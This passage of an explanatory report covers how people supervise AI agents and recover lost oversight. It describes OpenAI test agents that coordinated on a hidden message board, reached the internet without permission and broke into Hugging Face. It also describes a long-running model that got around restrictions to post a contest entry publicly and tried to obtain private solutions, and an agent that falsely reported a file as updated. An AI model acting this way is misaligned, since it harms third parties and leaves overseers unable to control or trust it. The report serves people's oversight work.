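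Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI investigated a security alert of its own on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. That was ten days after the intrusion began and seven after it ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been told. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

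Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before July. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents on an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. When agents caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't know about the board or what it meant. They repaired the system and let the tests resume.

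If the detection delay ends only when the responsible person finds out, rather than when anyone else in the company does, it lasted 55 days from the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. Better monitoring would have helped, and so would telling the right people what the monitoring had already found.

The agents' own written reasoning also contained strong evidence. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. Anyone who read a few of these passages would have stopped the test, but nobody seems to have read them in time. OpenAI says its current monitoring software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the software with hindsight from this incident, so the incident isn't a fair test of how well the software would catch the next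 one.

The tests themselves made trouble more likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have had no solution. Those 198, or 22% of the total, made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. An agent that never gives up will spend most of its time on tasks it can't do honestly, so a supervisor has good reason to look at the stuck ones first. (Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, and everything they did at Hugging Face earned them no extra marks.)

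Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The history of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, though that account reflects poorly on the company.

### How long it took people to find out

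| Case | What people delegated | What they still checked | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Translating 535,000 lines of code | Tests, AI reviews and much of the output | Up to eight weeks after the merge, for the 19 known faults |
| Research papers | Two open research questions | The finished papers | Almost six days for one early wrong turn |
| Replit | Building an app | The agent's replies and the app | Probably hours |
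| Amazon | Changes to a live service | No second approval, by the newspaper's account | Under 13 hours, if the newspaper is right |
| Meta | Analysing a technical question | Nothing before the agent posted its answer | Under two hours from the start of the exposure |
| Hugging Face | Cybersecurity exercises | Isolation and some security alerts | 7 to 10 days |

The longest known delay in discovering unauthorised access probably involved another OpenAI agent, which opened Medicare files in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August, more than a month and possibly almost three months later.

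People found out fastest when something they used stopped working, as when Lemkin's data disappeared and Amazon's service went down. But when an agent reads files it shouldn't, everything keeps working for the files' owner, and in the Hugging Face case the damage was at somebody else's company. An engineer who waits for complaints will therefore hear about deleted records long before copied ones. She has to look for copied records herself, for instance by checking which files her agents opened.

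These delays may not be typical, because the list leaves out incidents that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose people discover half of all incidents within a day and the other half after two years. Someone who listed the known cases after one year would find only the fast ones and conclude that people always notice within a day. The list is also biased in the other direction, because a mistake that someone fixes in five minutes rarely makes the news.

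We can't work out a failure rate from these cases, because nobody has good figures for how many jobs agents do or how many incidents go unreported. Suppose newspapers report ten serious incidents in a year in which agents do ten million jobs. The failure rate is one in a million if those are the only incidents, but one in 10,000 if newspapers hear about only one in a hundred. Companies also seem to disclose incidents in waves. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had broken into real systems during tests. The disclosures may have come then because the companies had started to look harder.

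Success stories have the same problem, because people whose agents wrecked a rewrite would be less likely to publish anything about it. A single case can show only that a method can work, as Bun's did, or that a safeguard can fail. The engineer can use the cases as a list of things to test in her own setup, but she has to get her error rate from her own records.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. A small number of employees used it day to day under monitoring, and OpenAI paused it because of behavior that the company's tests before release hadn't revealed.

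In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. Its instructions were to post the results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest rules called for a public submission. The model followed the contest rules and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

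In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a check on one action at a time might approve all of them.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it to a limited group:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
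- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and that the ones they missed were all of low severity. One of those misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. The engineer would be unwise to treat the mistake as minor because the outcome was, since the next such command might run.

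On 20 July, OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. The same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Its monitoring had covered the restored model, but not the tests in which the agents that caused the most harm were working. The report is therefore weak evidence about what agents do in the parts of a company that aren't monitored.

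After the intrusion, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

This last change is probably the most useful for other supervisors, and it is easy to copy. On 27 June, the on-call staff looked at an alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, if that alert had counted as severe, they would have needed a good reason to continue rather than to stop. Thirty minutes may still be too long for a fast agent. The model that published its contest entry took about an hour to get past the restrictions, so a pause would have come in time only if the alert had gone off in the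 first half hour.

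## How can a supervisor keep an accurate picture of the work, and regain one that is lost?

A supervisor can lose track of the work without feeling less sure of it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code with hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were much better at finding the defect on some tasks than on others, but their confidence was about the same on every task.

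The engineer with ten agents therefore can't go by how sure she feels. She needs checks that she could fail.

### Signs that the picture has gone

One sign that a supervisor has lost an accurate picture of the work is that she can't predict what an agent will do next. Before opening a session, she can write down which files she expects the agent to have changed and what it will do next, and then check. Endsley measured situation awareness in a similar way, by freezing a simulation and asking people what was happening and what would happen next. The idea is well established in aviation, but no study of AI agents seems to have tested whether supervisors who predict badly also miss more harmful changes. A wrong prediction may also mean that the agent has gone off course, so she should open the log in either case.

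Another sign is that she can't explain a recent change without asking the agent. tianpan.co's *Approval fatigue* (2026) suggests asking people to explain a decision they approved an hour ago, and concludes that if they can't, they exercised no judgement when they approved it. This is a practitioner's opinion, and a little harsh, since people also forget decisions they made carefully. People can also give a plausible but wrong explanation, so the engineer should give hers first and then compare it with the code.

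Faster approval of harder work is a better-researched warning sign. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats it as a warning if review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if review times don't rise with the complexity of the work. It also suggests tracking how often a reviewer disagrees with the agent, an idea adapted from a study of alert fatigue in medicine. Yu and colleagues found that the code reviewers they followed approved more and commented less over time.

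Suppose the engineer used to spend 10 minutes reviewing a small change and 25 on a large one, and now spends 6 minutes on either. She may know the code better, or the agents may have improved, but neither explains why large changes no longer take her longer than small ones. Planting errors in the changes would help show whether she is reviewing the large ones less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues warn that recording review times is a form of workplace surveillance and that people will change their behavior to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer whose employer counts minutes per change can leave the page open without reading it.

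The clearest sign that a supervisor has lost an accurate picture of the work is that she hears about problems from outsiders. This is based on cases and common sense rather than experiments. The sign is hard to misread, but it comes late, after someone else has already found the damage.

A supervisor's memory of past failures is also a poor guide. Mittal and colleagues identified 23 types of failure in seven groups, such as misreporting, exceeding authority and wasting resources. They asked 73 users to recall a time when an agent had failed them, before showing them any of these types. Only 36 described a specific failure of this kind, and all the answers together covered only 14 of the 23 types. But when the researchers showed people short scenarios, every type had happened to at least one person. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apologies, 13 had experienced it, and none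 had mentioned it unprompted.

People who had lived through a failure also rated it as less serious than people who had only read about it, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it or just got used to it. To tell which, an engineer can record each failure when it happens and how long the repair took.

### How developers keep track

In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents. Each brought a task from a real project, worked on it for about 40 minutes with their usual tools while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised.

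The study found seven stages in developers' work with agents. Developers plan the task, then monitor the agent or wait while it works, and review what it produces. If something is wrong, they teach the agent by sending a correction, or they fix the problem by hand, then review again. Sometimes they also update assets, the instruction files and notes that will guide the agent next time.

Park and colleagues adapted these stages from Sheridan's framework for supervisory control, and two of their changes affect how well a supervisor keeps up. They made waiting its own stage, during which some developers work with another agent and at least one watches YouTube. They also replaced Sheridan's last stage, in which the supervisor learned from experience, with updating the files. This gives the agent the lesson for next time, but a developer can add a rule to a file without learning much herself.

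The study had 19 participants and used 40-minute tasks, so it couldn't track how a developer's understanding changes over months. The researchers had also shown all the participants Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, which may have influenced the stages they chose.

Park and colleagues analysed 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments from May to August 2026 and found that developers had to work at maintaining their understanding at several stages. Some read the code and talked with the agent while it worked. Others read the finished code to keep their "mental model" up to date, or still wrote the tricky architectural parts themselves. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Several kept notes for themselves, such as a page on what a feature was supposed to do, or a file listing the current state and next steps for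 when they returned.

These are good descriptions of what developers do, but they don't show what works. Park and colleagues picked the threads with the most material on supervision, so the people in them probably think about it more than most. They call for studies of whether more planning reduces later corrections and how different ways of supervising affect errors.

### What an automatic overview can take away

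ParallelPilot, a tool built by Long and colleagues, automates much of this record-keeping. Before the agents start, it flags tasks that would change the same files. While they work, it keeps a full record of each session, along with a medium-length summary and a very short one. A dashboard shows a card for each task, which turns yellow and blinks when an agent needs an answer.

The 16 developers who tested the tool got more work done with it. Their ratings of how clearly they could picture overall progress rose from 3.4 to 6.1 out of 7, but their sense of control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3. When asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

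The interviews suggest why control lagged behind. Two developers said that checking each session by hand made them reconstruct what the agent was doing, which fixed it in their memory. The dashboard made that effort unnecessary, so they stopped doing it. One described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". Some of the tedious work of keeping track may therefore keep a supervisor informed.

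That explanation needs a proper test. Long and colleagues didn't ask anyone to review code systematically and didn't measure how well the developers understood it. Nearly all the developers were also fairly new to running several agents at once. Still, the researchers make a sensible suggestion, that tools should show more detail for some tasks than for others. The engineer should see much more detail about a change to the structure of her database than about a corrected typo.

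### Checking agents in the laboratory

Scientists face a harder version of this problem, because an analysis can run without errors and still be wrong about the biology. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, written for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to distinguish between auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it. In a talk on the research, Singh said that oversight works only if users can understand what an agent is doing, observe the right parts of its work, constrain its actions, and intervene before a small mistake becomes a serious failure.

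Fieldwork in one laboratory can show how oversight breaks down, but not how often. Other studies of biologists show why a user may need all four abilities. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an agent that tested hypotheses about genes. In one round it had to identify paralogs, which are genes copied from the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it counted every gene starting with "CD" as one family, even though genes with similar names may not share an ancestor. Auditing agents later found the error, which undermined the round's conclusion. Because the code had run successfully, a supervisor who knew only that the round had finished would have had no reason to doubt the conclusion.

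*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) draws on 14 sessions studying biologists' workflows, a pilot, and observations of ten biologists using an agent called Claude Science on their own tissue data. To judge the agent's work, the ten biologists had to obtain suitable evidence, sometimes by doing extra work in other software, and then interpret it using what they knew about the tissue. The study is too small to establish how accurate such checks are. To check her invoices, the engineer likewise needs evidence from outside the agent's report and enough knowledge of billing to recognise a wrong figure.

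### Do today's agents make their supervisors worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving its actions, following a long technical record and foreseeing what might go wrong. Current products are designed around what the agent produces rather than what she needs to understand, so she relies on quick judgements. The more she does this, the less she practises the skills that careful judgement requires.

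The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries over ones that prompt hard questions, making the next model's work harder to scrutinise. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the paper doesn't measure whether it is happening.

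Their remedies cover how agents are designed and how organisations use them. A tool could make the user record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or ask what assumption her approval rests on. It could hold back consequential actions until she has verified something specific. An employer could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. The person who approves the work shouldn't gain from approving it. The researchers came up with two of the ideas themselves, which are to check whether reviewers ask for more evidence as the stakes rise and whether an agent's style changes as its user tires.

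To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. They also argue that better tools help but won't solve the problem, because tools can't fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise. The ParallelPilot results fit this argument about tools fairly well.

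A stronger objection is that closer involvement uses up the time delegation was supposed to save. If the engineer spent two minutes writing down her own view before each of the week's 200 changes, she would spend almost seven hours a week on it. Few of the remedies have been tested on agent work, so she doesn't know how much those hours would help. Much of the supporting research concerns other kinds of automation, and one of the cited studies measured the brain activity of people writing essays with AI. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

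Mitchell and colleagues are probably right that companies leave too much of the work of oversight to users, but the claim that overseeing agents degrades the overseer goes further than the evidence. Passi is an author of their paper, of *The Oversight Fallacy* and of the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, so agreement among the three counts for less than it would from separate teams. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends judging oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how much it strains them and how well they recover from failures. Until somebody tests the remedies that way, the engineer should save the time-consuming ones for changes where a mistake would do serious damage.

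### Plans, full readings, manual work and fewer tasks

Reviewing plans takes little time and helps a supervisor stay informed. If the engineer's 200 changes come from 20 instructions, spending 15 minutes on the plan for each instruction would take her five hours a week. Developers in the threads that Park and colleagues studied said that planning gave them a clear understanding of a feature before any code existed. But plans omit details, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a single command. Agents also don't always follow the plan. According to Mitchell and colleagues, developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, but departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues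 collected. The engineer therefore has to compare the finished work with the plan.

She can also spend about three hours each week reading one task in full, from her instruction through the log to all ten changes. A random sample of ten single changes would give her a better estimate of the error rate, but it wouldn't show her how the parts of a task fit together. She should choose the task at random most weeks, and sometimes pick one from the part of the program she knows least.

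Doing some of the work by hand helps the supervisor keep the skill to judge it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, compares this to pilots having to fly regularly without autopilot, and argues that employers should require such practice instead of relying on good intentions. Experiments suggest that people can lose skills to automation, but they don't show how much practice prevents it, so a figure such as half a day a week is a guess. She should spend that time on work she might have to take over, such as the billing code, and leave the help pages to the agents.

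Finally, she can limit how many different tasks are running at once. In Long and colleagues' interviews, one developer couldn't remember their own instructions to the agent in another window. Ten agents translating ten similar files may be easier to follow than three working on billing, security and search, so it makes more sense to limit the number of different tasks than the number of agents.

The plans, the full reading and the manual work take 12 hours a week. If she also spends 10 hours reading 50 random changes, her leverage falls from 20 changes an hour to about nine. That is still nearly twice what she would get by reading everything, but 12 hours a week is a lot to spend on habits whose benefits nobody has measured. She could save some of that time by reviewing plans only for risky tasks.

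### Regaining the picture

Suppose a customer complains that an invoice has the wrong due date. The engineer has been busy with a product launch for two weeks and has approved changes after only a glance. She can't explain any of the recent work on dates. Her agents have made 400 changes from 40 instructions, in about 4,800 actions. The procedure below is untested as a whole, but each step deals with a weakness that researchers or users have described.

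A supervisor who has lost track of the work should first stop new work. She holds all releases, removes the agents' permission to change the live service, saves their logs and pauses each agent at a safe point. An agent that is halfway through moving customer records should finish or reverse the move first, because leaving the database half-moved may be worse. She needs the authority to do all this. Singh argues that organisations should give people real power to pause agents, and an engineer whose manager insists on keeping the agents busy can't complete this step.

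Next, she lists the actions that nobody can undo. At the rate Anthropic estimated, there would be about 38. She should check the email service's and the database's own records as well as the agents' logs, because a log may show that an agent ran a script but not that the script sent 300 emails. She also lists problems that will soon become permanent, such as the invoices due to go out on Friday, and deals with those first.

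Then she reconstructs the state of the work from the logs and the code. For each of the 40 instructions, she writes down what she asked for, what changed, what depends on it and what remains unfinished. She reads the agent's summary only after that, and compares it with the raw logs, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. Agents' reports can be wrong. A Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' study, for example, discovered that one of 15 files hadn't been updated, although the agent had reported otherwise. If a summary and a log disagree, the engineer reads that whole task. If she can see what an agent did but can't tell whether it was right, she asks a colleague who knows the billing code.

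After that, she tests a random sample of 40 changes. For each one, she asks what she would see if the change were wrong, and looks for that. For example, the tests might pass even if the new date format breaks the invoices, so she recalculates last month's invoices with the old program and the new one and compares them. Even if she finds no harmful changes in the sample, there could still be more than 20 among the 400, so she can't conclude that the rest are safe. But the sample does test her reconstruction, and if it includes effects that her notes left out, she isn't ready to restart.

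| Step | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check actions that can't be undone | 38 actions at 3 minutes | 2 hours |
| Reconstruct the state | 40 instructions at 10 minutes | 7 hours |
| Test a sample | 40 changes at 12 minutes | 8 hours |

The 17 hours don't include repairs, and the pause delays about 85 new changes. Reading all 400 would take 80 hours.

When she resumes, she starts with three agents, which produce about 60 changes a week. She can read those in 12 hours. She adds another agent only after two weeks in which she could predict what the agents would do and explain what they had changed, and she drops one when she can no longer do both. Getting back to ten agents would take her at least 14 weeks, and she may lose track at six.
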